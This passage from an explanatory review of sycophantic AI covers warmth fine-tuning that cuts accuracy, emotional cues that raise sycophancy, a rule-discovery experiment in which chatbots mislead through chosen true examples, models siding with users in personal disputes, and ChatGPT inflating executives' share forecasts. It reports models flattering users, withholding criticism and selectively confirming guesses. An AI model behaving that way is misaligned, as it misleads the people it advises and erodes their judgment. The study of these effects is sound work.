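The objection is weaker for the larger models. Cold versions of Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o were trained on the same conversations and lost little or no accuracy, whereas a mismatch in the data should have made them less accurate too. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate, so their training could have caused more forgetting.

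The effect of sadness is even harder to explain by forgetting. Llama-8B lost 0.3 points on plain questions and 13.0 when the user mentioned feeling sad. If fine-tuning had simply erased some of its knowledge, the two losses should have been about equal. Shi and colleagues did not put emotional questions to the models they had trained on untouched conversations, which would have been the natural way to settle this.

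Their own data also contain some evidence against warm training. A second experiment used 4,803 examples chosen to match the subjects of the tests, and most of the accuracy losses disappeared. One copy of each model learned to be warm about everything, while another learned a tone suited to the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm copies scored between 7 and 29 points lower. Warm training may therefore leave accuracy on exam questions largely intact and still make a model less honest.

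Together, the two studies support a narrower claim than the headline. Training for warmth can cause factual errors, and probably did in the larger models. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the training data, and some of what Ibrahim and colleagues measured in the smaller models may have had little to do with warmth.

### Users' emotions and newer models

Emotional language from a user can change a model's answers even without warmth training. Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences, such as "Please. I'm begging you. I need help," to 1,664 test questions. The standard Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering. However, honesty scores rose in all six versions they tested. A distressed user may therefore get a more careful answer to one question but no useful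 answer to another.

In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on judgments instead of facts. Each model first evaluated a stranger's account of a personal conflict, then replied to the same account as if the user had written it. The researchers measured how often a model that had found the narrator at fault withheld this from the user. A note that the user had been lonely raised that rate by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for distress and 7.8 for joy. Claude's rate hardly changed when such a note appeared in its background instructions, but it rose by 16 points when users mentioned their distress themselves. Because these questions have no correct answers, the results show how often models withheld criticism, not how accurate they were.

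Nobody appears to have repeated the warmth training on the leading models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who told current models to put accuracy first and found that they over-corrected. GPT-6 Astra failed to give validation that the user deserved in 15.5% of test cases, up from 0.9%, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 12.8%, up from 1.8%. It is evidently still hard to make newer models less sycophantic without also making them colder, at least with a simple instruction alone.

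Ibrahim and colleagues used models from 2024 and did the warmth training themselves. A large developer can reward accuracy and warmth together, which might avoid the problem. Smaller companies that build companion apps are more likely to fine-tune an existing model, much as the researchers did. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have overstated the risk if people rarely combine factual questions with personal disclosures and emotional cues.

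No one in the study acted on the answers. The error rates count all wrong answers equally, although a wrong diagnosis could push a patient's estimate across the threshold for treatment, while a wrong answer about a war would rarely change any decision. Because these errors are factual, a user could find them by checking, unlike one-sided evidence or misplaced certainty, but people may not check a friendly answer. Dolan (2026), in *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, quotes Ibrahim as saying that the lesson is not that warmth is bad, but that it "isn't a signal of reliability".

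## A rule-discovery experiment: misled by true examples

In an experiment published in February 2026, Batista and Griffiths studied selective evidence without the factual errors that the warm models made. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers while a chatbot showed them examples that obeyed it, so the chatbot could mislead them only through its choice of true examples. Only about one in seventeen of those who used an ordinary chatbot found the rule, yet on average this group grew more confident in its guesses.

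### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The experiment adapts a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the triple 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. They proposed their own triples, learned whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of the 29 announced the correct rule on their first try, and 21 eventually did.

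Most people start with a guess that is too specific, such as "even numbers going up by two", and test it with triples that fit it, such as 8-10-12. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) explains that every triple that fits the narrow guess also fits the broader rule, so the answer is always yes. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1-3-5, can reveal that it is too narrow. In Wason's study, people who were right the first time had proposed an average of 1.79 triples that broke their guess for each one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for those who were wrong.

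Testing a guess with examples that fit it is often sensible, because it can show that the guess is too broad. If the guess were "any increasing numbers" and the rule were "increasing even numbers", 1-2-3 would fit the guess but get a no. Wason designed the puzzle so that people's first guesses would be too narrow, and Batista and Griffiths rely on the same feature.

The researchers changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even", in any order. Participants also no longer chose the triples. A chatbot asked for each person's current guess and then showed a new triple that fitted the rule, so any bias in the examples came from the chatbot.

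### How true examples create false certainty

Suppose a user playing a small version of the game is considering two rules and gives each a 50% chance. The narrow rule, "even numbers going up by two", allows 10 triples. The true rule, "all even", allows 100, including those 10.

An honest source draws its example at random from the 100 triples that the true rule allows. Nine times in ten, the narrow rule forbids that triple, so she can discard the rule immediately.

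A sycophantic source draws its examples from the triples that fit the rule she guesses. If she guesses the narrow rule, she might see 8-10-12, which she assumes came from the hidden rule. The narrow rule would produce this triple one time in 10, and the true rule one time in 100. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, her odds move from 1:1 to 10:1 in favour of the narrow rule, a confidence of 10/11, or 91%. A second such example takes the odds to 100:1 and her confidence to 99%.

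Both examples obey the true rule, and her arithmetic is correct. Her only mistake is her assumption about how the source chose the examples. If she knew that it would pick examples to fit her guess whatever the hidden rule was, 8-10-12 would be equally likely under both rules and her confidence would stay at 50%. Whether real users discount an agreeable adviser in this way is a separate question. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) also found in simulations that a chatbot limited to true facts can mislead by selecting which ones to present.

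People do consider where examples come from when given a reason to. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, participants who saw sets of similar examples drew narrower conclusions when they believed the examples came from the category in question than when they believed the examples were random.

Agreement pushes some users towards the narrow rule and others away from it. Take 100 users who start with the same even odds, of whom 50 name the narrow rule and 50 name the true one. All 50 who name the narrow rule become 91% sure of it. Of the 50 who name the true rule, 45 see a triple that eliminates the narrow one. The other 5 see a triple that fits both rules, so they also become 91% sure of the narrow one. The group now has 55 people at 91% and 45 at zero, so its average belief in the narrow rule is still 55 × (10/11) / 100 = 50%. With an honest source,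 90 of the 100 would have discarded the narrow rule and the average would have fallen to 9%.

Batista and Griffiths prove that the same holds for any set of rules. Let p(h) be a user's current belief in rule h, and p(d | h) the chance that rule h produces example d. After seeing d, the user's belief in h is

p(d | h) p(h) / m(d), where m(d) = Σ p(d | h′) p(h′), summed over all rules h′.

Here m(d) is how probable the user thought d was beforehand. With a sycophantic source, m(d) is also how often d actually appears, because users name each rule h′ with probability p(h′) and the source then draws from that rule. The average belief after one example, summed over all examples d, is therefore

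Σ m(d) × p(d | h) p(h) / m(d) = p(h) Σ p(d | h) = p(h).

The two m(d) terms cancel, so the average belief does not change. The calculation does not depend on which rule is true, so further conversation brings the users as a group no closer to the true rule. Individual beliefs do keep changing, and if the conversations went on long enough, about half of the 100 users would become virtually certain of the narrow rule and the other half of the true one.

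The proof assumes that people name a rule with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so someone who is 60% sure of a rule names it 60% of the time. If people always name the rule they think most likely, agreement can make the average worse. If all 100 users had leant slightly towards the narrow rule and said so, they would all have ended up about 91% sure of it. This may be closer to what happens in the 2-4-6 task, where most first guesses are too narrow.

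### Five versions of a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online, paid them $1.10 each, and had each person talk to one of five versions of GPT-5.1. Everyone started with the triple 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They then guessed and rated again after each of two new triples. A final answer counted as correct only if it required the numbers to be even and nothing else, so "even numbers increasing by 2" was wrong.

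| Version | How it chose each new triple | Participants who found the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | From a fixed list of random even triples | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To break the person's guess (2-8-14 for "increases by 2") | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about triples, but told to validate the person enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit the person's guess (8-10-12 for "increases by 2") | 8.4% |
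| Default | No instruction about triples or tone | 5.9% |

Discovery rates differed significantly overall, largely because of the group that saw random triples. That group found the rule five times as often as people with the default chatbot, a gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). This comparison was exploratory, but the gap is far too large to attribute to chance.

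The comparisons the researchers had planned in advance gave weaker results. The default group's discovery rate was 8.2 points below the disconfirming group's, a difference that was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The researchers had predicted that the confirming group would also do worse than the disconfirming group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.143). The confirming group did not differ significantly from the default group either. Batista and Griffiths call the confirming and default groups statistically equivalent, but their test allowed differences of up to 11.9 points, about twice the default group's discovery rate.

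Random triples worked better than triples chosen to prove people wrong. One likely reason is that random triples tend to break several patterns at once. For example, three different numbers in random order are increasing only one time in six. By contrast, 2-8-14 breaks "increases by 2" but still climbs in equal steps, so a person can switch to another guess that is too narrow.

The results for confidence were much clearer. Between the first and third rounds, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the default. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random triples. The confirming and default groups both differed significantly from the disconfirming group, but not from each other. The default group's rise was small but itself statistically significant.

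The same contrast appeared among people who never found the rule. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 points with the disconfirming one. About seven in ten people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but most of them had reason to know that their guess was unreliable. Such doubt is useful when a decision depends on the answer, because people who doubt their guess can look for more evidence before acting.

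The participants differed somewhat from the ideal user in the two-rule example, whose confidence goes from 50% to 99% after two agreeable triples. They probably started out fairly sure, so their confidence had less room to rise. The random group's confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points, so it must have started at 57 or higher. The ideal user also becomes certain of the true rule as soon as she discards the narrow one. Many participants evidently had no second rule in mind, so they lost confidence in their guess without finding a better one.

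### Tone or choice of evidence

The agreeable chatbot was told to make people feel intelligent and correct, but not which triples to show. Its group discovered the rule at twice the default group's rate, but that was roughly 12 people against 6, with about 100 in each group, and the difference could easily be chance. If a flattering tone were what kept people from the rule, this group should have done worst. Changing the triples raised discovery fivefold, so the choice of evidence apparently mattered much more than the tone in this task.

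The experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of flattery from the effect of which triples people saw. The instruction to flatter may have changed which triples the model picked, and no version combined flattery with random triples. Perhaps people who have just been praised find it easier to dismiss an example that doesn't fit their guess.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating them, using political opinions instead of number rules. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the third of three experiments, 1,183 people talked to versions of GPT-5, Claude or Gemini that either agreed or disagreed with them. Some of these chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated people's views or disagreed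 with them.

Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly because of the one-sided facts they gave. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation, so tone may matter indirectly, by making people more willing to return to a source of one-sided facts. Across the three experiments, people consistently preferred the agreeable chatbots and mistakenly saw them as unbiased. The user in the Bayesian argument makes the same mistake. In an experiment on personal disputes, changing the tone of agreeable replies also did not remove their effect, according to The Decoder.

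### Why an ordinary chatbot confirms guesses

The default chatbot had no instruction to confirm people's guesses, but its users fared much like those of the confirming version. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons. Training on users' ratings may have taught the model to agree, as in the April 2025 update. The model may also treat a request for help with a guess as a request to verify it. And because a language model generates probable continuations, it may favour examples consistent with what the user has just said.

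Another possible reason is that models have a general habit of illustrating a hypothesis with cases that fit it, and a user's guess may trigger that habit. Jhaveri and colleagues had eleven language models play Wason's game as the guesser, with no user to agree with. The models mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guesses. GPT-4o proposed one triple that didn't fit its guess for every four that did, about the same ratio as the people in Wason's study whose first answer was wrong. Models that made more of an effort to disprove their guesses found the rule more often, and *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) reports a similar link across 1,200 rule-discovery games.

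If this is right, training a model to flatter less would not necessarily fix its choice of examples, but more specific instructions might. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts borrowed from psychology. One asked for a triple with an opposite property, and the other told the model to look for two complementary rules at once. Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, the average discovery rate rose from 42% to 56%. The prompts helped the other models less consistently. The parallel with Batista and Griffiths's experiment is only suggestive, because their chatbot was running the game, while these models were searching for a rule they did not know.

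### From number triples to decisions

In the random group, 16.1% of participants dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who dropped out were those making the least progress, the random group's discovery rate is too high. But this can't explain much of the gap between the groups, because about 25% of the random group would still have found the rule if everyone who dropped out had stayed and failed.

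It is less clear how far the result extends beyond the puzzle. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a game with nothing at stake and saw only two new triples. A longer conversation would let agreeable examples accumulate, but it would also give people more chances to become suspicious. Batista and Griffiths say that beliefs about politics or social life may be harder to shift than a guess about numbers. But they also think the effect could be stronger on those subjects, because developers train models heavily to avoid giving offence when discussing them.

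*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of everyday tasks, found no such effect on confidence. Participants held discussions with chatbots that ranged from objective to strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.382 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the versions (p = 0.298). They did notice the difference in manner, rating the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. This fits the idea that tone affects how people feel about a conversation more than what they conclude from it. A sycophantic chatbot may not always make people more confident than an ordinary one would.

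When an assistant does select its examples, a few can change a decision. Suppose the woman with the bad knee thinks there is a 10% chance that the treatment helps everyone like her and a 90% chance that it helps only half. She therefore estimates the probability that it will work for her as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is below the 0.6 she needs. She tells a chatbot that she is leaning towards yes, and it describes a real patient who got better. That story is twice as likely if the treatment helps everyone, so her estimate rises to 0.59. A second success story raises it to 0.65, and she takes the treatment. If the treatment really helps only half of patients and the chatbot had picked two of them at random, there would have been a 75% chance that at least one had got worse, which would have ruled out the idea that the treatment helps everyone.

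People can also cause this themselves through the questions they ask. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies on subjects including health and finance, using tools such as Google and ChatGPT. People's existing beliefs shaped their search terms, and the tools returned results that matched those terms narrowly, which limited how much people changed their minds. A patient who asks for success stories will get them even from a model with no tendency to flatter. Prompting people to correct for their narrow searches had little effect, but people revised their beliefs more when Leung and Urminsky modified a search engine and a chatbot to return broader results.

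## Personal disputes: advice that takes the user's side

An assistant asked about a quarrel usually has only one person's account of it, and there may be no correct answer that could show the user to be mistaken. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), people who received replies that took their side felt more justified and were less willing to apologise than people who received disapproving ones.

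### How often models side with the user

Before the experiments, the researchers surveyed 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models whose weights anyone can download. They used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a human answer from a highly rated Reddit comment or a professional advice columnist.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, the top comment said yes.
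- 6,560 sentences from another advice forum, in which people mention something potentially harmful that they have done or might do, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document.

For the r/AmITheAsshole posts, the models could reply only with a verdict on whether the writer was at fault. For the other two sets they answered freely, and GPT-4o sorted the answers into four categories: explicit approval of the user's action, explicit disapproval, implicit approval (such as answering the question without commenting on the action) and neutral. Two human checkers agreed with each other on only 49% of a sample when they used all four categories, but on 84% when they considered only the explicit ones. The researchers therefore left out the implicit and neutral answers and calculated

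endorsement rate = explicit approvals / (explicit approvals + explicit disapprovals).

Even explicit approval can sound detached. The models rarely told users outright that they were right (Stanford University, 2026). One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

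### What "49% more often" means

The paper's abstract states that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is a difference in percentage points, but Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported it as "49 percent more likely than a human", which sounds like a relative increase.

The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives a human endorsement rate of 39.1% on the advice requests. The models' rates ranged from 77.2% to 94.3% and averaged 87.4%. The difference between the average and the human rate is 48.3 percentage points, close to the 49 in the abstract and the 48 in the paper's results. In relative terms, the models' average rate was more than 120% higher than the human rate, so readers who take the abstract's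 49% as a relative increase will underestimate the gap.

However, the researchers left out 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones, and the size of the gap depends on these exclusions. The preprint also gives the counts needed to compare all answers.

| Share of all answers to the advice requests | Humans | Average of the 11 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit approval | 12% | 25% |
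| Explicit disapproval | 19% | 3% |
| Implicit approval or neutral | 68% | 72% |

The models still approved about twice as often as people did, but the gap is now 13 points. Mistral-7B and Qwen approved about as rarely as people did. Much of the headline difference in endorsement rates arises because the models rarely criticised anyone. If they had approved in 25% of answers but disapproved as often as people did, in 19%, their endorsement rate would have been about 57%.

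### Blamed writers and harmful acts

On the r/AmITheAsshole posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In one post, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

The human rate on these posts was 0% because the researchers selected only posts where the top comment blamed the writer. A model that answered at random would have sided with half of these writers, so the 51% could reflect poor judgment as well as sycophancy. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking how often the same models blame writers whom readers had cleared, or how they judge a conflict that isn't the user's own. Li and colleagues made the second comparison in their study of emotional cues and found that models do withhold criticism from the person involved.

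On the sentences about harmful acts, the endorsement rate averaged 47%, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen to 70.7% for DeepSeek-V3. There was no human comparison. The acts varied widely in seriousness. About 5% of the sentences concerned something illegal and 12% self-harm, while over 40% were about immaturity, rudeness or hurting a relationship.

Only about 10% of all answers explicitly approved of the harmful act the user mentioned, since most answers were again implicit or neutral. The approval rate of nearly half counts only explicit verdicts. GPT-5's rate of 56.6%, for example, is based on 502 explicit verdicts out of more than 6,400 answers. But an answer that helps with a harmful plan without commenting on it would count as implicit approval, so the 10% figure probably understates the problem.

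### Three experiments on being in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. In one conflict, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, although his brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. His brother's wife finds out and cries for the rest of the day. The top Reddit comment on each conflict had blamed the person who posted it, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's agreeable reply or a disapproving one that GPT-4o had written using a human commenter's arguments.

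In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants had to have experienced something very similar to one of four situations, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. When the researchers gave the same conversation histories to standard GPT-4o and GPT-5, both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the agreeable version did.

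Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had been in the right. They also rated three statements about repairing the relationship: that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three ratings. The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeable reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on the seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

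| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smaller but still clear for real conflicts. On average, people who talked to the disapproving chatbot rated themselves near the middle of the scale, and those who talked to the agreeable one rated themselves about a point higher. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot were also about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. People may be harder to sway about their own quarrels because they know far more about them than about one they have just read.

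In the live chat, fewer than 10% of the agreeable chatbot's replies considered the other person's perspective, while the disapproving chatbot did so much more often. This omission resembles the selective evidence in the number-rule experiment and could explain part of the effect. But a reply that blames the user almost has to mention the person who was hurt, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the verdict from the effect of the missing perspective.

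### Endorsement without friendly wording

The first experiment also varied the tone. One agreeable reply to the man with the pregnancy news began "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong", while the neutral version began "You're not in the wrong." Disapproving replies also came in two versions, one that sounded like a close friend and one that sounded like a machine.

Tone made no significant difference to either outcome. The warm version raised people's sense of being in the right by 0.15 points (−0.16 to 0.47) when the reply was disapproving and by 0.08 points when it was agreeable. Tone could still have a small effect, but not one close to the 2.07 points that came from changing the verdict. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to fix the problem. If a developer removed the greetings and emojis but left the verdicts alone, users would probably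 be just as convinced that they were right.

This is consistent with the finding that warmth training makes models less accurate. That training changed what the models said as well as how friendly they sounded, whereas the researchers here kept the content nearly constant. The result also fits the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which validation alone did little to change political attitudes.

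The neutral-toned reply still offered some validation, telling the man that his wish to share the news was understandable and that he should not feel guilty. The experiment therefore separated endorsement from friendly wording, but not from comfort. In the live chat, both versions of the chatbot were instructed to be polite and empathic and to acknowledge feelings where appropriate, yet their users reached different views of who was right. This suggests that approval of the action mattered more than sympathy, although neither experiment varied sympathy on its own.

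In the second experiment, AI wrote all the replies in the neutral tone, but the researchers told participants that the reply came from either an AI system or another person. The label did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although people trusted the supposed human more, by 1.09 points for integrity and 0.56 for competence. A notice that advice comes from an AI may therefore make users more sceptical of the adviser without reducing the advice's influence on them.

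Agreement had a larger effect on participants' sense of being right and their willingness to repair the relationship when they thought the adviser was objective. The researchers argue that perceived objectivity makes sycophancy more harmful. But they measured this perception instead of assigning it at random, and people may call a reply objective because it has convinced them. Users seem bad at noticing the bias. In the live chat, 7% of those who talked to the agreeable chatbot spontaneously described it as unbiased or objective, compared with 8% for the disapproving one.

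### Trust in the agreeable version

Participants preferred the advice that took their side. In the live chat, they rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, and their trust was 8% higher in its competence and 9% higher in its integrity. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. These differences are modest, but a similar preference among users encouraged OpenAI to release a flattering model in the April 2025 update.

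*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would choose agreement over the alternatives, more directly than a rating after one conversation can. Its first author had also led the warmth-training study, and Cheng and Lee were co-authors. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with a third expected by chance. They tended to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who picked another chatbot to say that their choice had given the most useful advice.

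### The missing middle

All three experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, and none included a group that received no advice. The one-point gap in the live chat therefore has several possible explanations. Without advice, people might have rated themselves at 4, in which case agreement raised the rating to 5, or at 5, in which case disapproval lowered it to 4. A mixture of the two effects could also explain the gap. The paper's statement that sycophancy "increased" people's sense of being right by 25% is a comparison with a group whose chatbot had instructions to find their conduct morally unacceptable.

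Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They say one is hard to design because people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

The follow-up by Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot. GPT-4o wrote each answer without instructions to take a side, and a second pass removed any remaining validation. In a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with an agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no less able to take the other person's perspective. This suggests that disapproval may have produced much of the original gap.

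That is not conclusive either, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, and people can decline to apologise without blaming anyone. If people do read neutral replies as approval, the comparison also understates the effect of agreement relative to no advice. Measuring that effect would require a group that decides without AI, as in some experiments on economic decisions.

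The original comparison is still useful to someone choosing between assistants, though. An assistant that usually sides with its users can leave them with different intentions than one that tells them when they seem to be at fault, regardless of which one changes their initial intentions more.

### Whether the user was wrong

A person who becomes more confident of being right has been misled only if that confidence is unjustified. For the imagined conflicts, the evidence that the user was wrong is the top comment on Reddit, which is a weak standard, especially when reasonable people could disagree. In another of the four conflicts, a wealthy woman gives her cousin's 14-year-old daughter a designer purse and a Cartier ring, the same presents her own daughter received. The girl's mother is furious at being outspent. The Reddit verdict went against the giver, but GPT-4o cleared her, and many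 people might agree with it.

The live chats had no outside verdict on who was right. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts in which either side could have a good case, partly so that participants' views could change and partly to avoid distressing them. They then randomly assigned participants a chatbot that agreed or disapproved, regardless of who had behaved badly. Some users of the agreeable chatbot were presumably in the right, and some users of the disapproving one may have apologised when they had done nothing wrong. The live experiment therefore shows that an AI's verdict influences people, but it cannot show how often that verdict leads them to a worse judgment.

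In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted that the experiments establish a causal link but questioned the methods. Meng objected that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people deal with each other in real life, where they are likely to be sycophantic too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). For example, a friend who hears about the Christmas announcement might well say it wasn't the man's fault.

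Cheng and colleagues conceded in their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as external and neutral. They also reported that the results held when paid online workers' judgments replaced Reddit's. They consider it an open question whether close friends would side with the user more or less often than these strangers.

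### From intentions to relationships

Almost all the outcomes were ratings of what people thought or intended. The closest measure to behaviour was a message that participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. But the recipients were imaginary, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so an admission of fault partly restated the verdict they had just reached.

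In the live chat, a half-point drop in willingness to repair would change the decision only for people who were already close to undecided, and the averages don't show how many people that was. The researchers did not check later whether anyone had apologised, and some of the conflicts may have been settled long before. On the other hand, the study used mild conflicts and a single conversation, so it provides little evidence about someone who consults an agreeable assistant every night during a failing marriage.

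Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated use in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal problems with a chatbot in 12 sessions. People who used the agreeable chatbot reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than those who used the neutral one. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Intellectual humility scores did not differ.

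Another of the study's experiments suggests a possible reason. After one conversation with the agreeable chatbot, people expected a friend, partner or relative to need slightly more effort to understand them, and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. Agreeable advice might therefore harm a relationship by making a difficult conversation seem less necessary, even if it doesn't make the user blame anyone.

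## Executives' share-price forecasts and the effect of confident answers

In a personal dispute, a chatbot can take the user's side. A question such as what a share will cost next month has no sides, but a chatbot's answer can still mislead people by sounding more certain than its evidence allows. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, about 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price and then consulted either ChatGPT or one another. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic, and their forecasts got worse.

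### One share, one month

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports the results of a forecasting experiment. Each participant saw a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, a chipmaker whose value had soared with demand for AI, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned people either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone submitted a revised forecast.

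| | After ChatGPT | After talking to peers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average change in forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
| Error, compared with first forecasts | Larger | Smaller |
| Forecasts that included decimals | More common | Less common |

The groups began with similar forecasts, so the $7.31 difference between the two changes is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT rather than peers affected the revisions. But no group revised its forecasts alone, so the experiment can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the peers'. ChatGPT accounts for the whole difference if people revising alone would have cut their forecasts by $2.20, and the peers account for all of it if those people would have raised them by $5.11. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal disputes lacked a similar comparison.

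The result for accuracy is weaker than one would expect with 300 participants, because everyone who forecasts the same share on the same day faces the same outcome. If the first forecasts averaged $140 and the price ended the month at $130, the ChatGPT group's average forecast would go from $10 too high to $15.11 too high, while the peer group's would improve to $7.80 too high. If the price had ended at $150 instead, the ChatGPT group would have been only $4.89 too low and the peer group $12.20 too low, and the article could have reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. The experiment shows that ChatGPT made people more optimistic than their colleagues did, but whether this optimism was a mistake depended heavily on how Nvidia's share price moved.

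Decimals are also a rough measure of overconfidence. A forecast of $142.37 implies more precision than "about $140", but a participant could have copied it from ChatGPT's answer without feeling sure of it. A group that compromises may also prefer a round number. It would have been more informative to ask each participant for a range they were 80% sure would contain the price, then check how often the ranges did.

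### Extrapolation, authority and missing colleagues

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT, which had no live market data, encouraged people to assume that Nvidia's past rise would continue. A study by Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, makes this plausible. They asked language models to forecast returns from past returns and price charts. The models gave too much weight to recent performance, even though share prices tend to reverse over short periods. Their forecasts were also optimistic compared with both past and later returns.

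The tendency to extrapolate is hard to remove with instructions. According to notes that Princeton (2026) published on a talk by Green, models extrapolated more strongly than people do when asked to gauge sentiment about the stock market. Telling them to think step by step, use a statistical model and beware of this bias removed at most a third of the effect. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) also found recurring failures in four models' share recommendations, including financial misconceptions and reliance on outdated information.

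If extrapolation was the main cause, the executives received a biased forecast that might have misled them in any tone. Parra-Moyano and colleagues also propose that ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers impressed many participants, who gave them more weight than their own judgment. This is plausible, but everyone in the ChatGPT group received answers in its usual tone. Testing the explanation would require giving people the same forecast in confident and hesitant wording.

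The researchers' remaining explanations are that ChatGPT lacked the "fear of heights" that a steep price chart can give people, and that it could not create the social pressure that leads people to moderate their views in front of colleagues who might think them naive. The peer group's lower forecasts fit these explanations. But the same caution would have made those forecasts less accurate if the share price had kept climbing, so the result does not show that groups generally forecast better.

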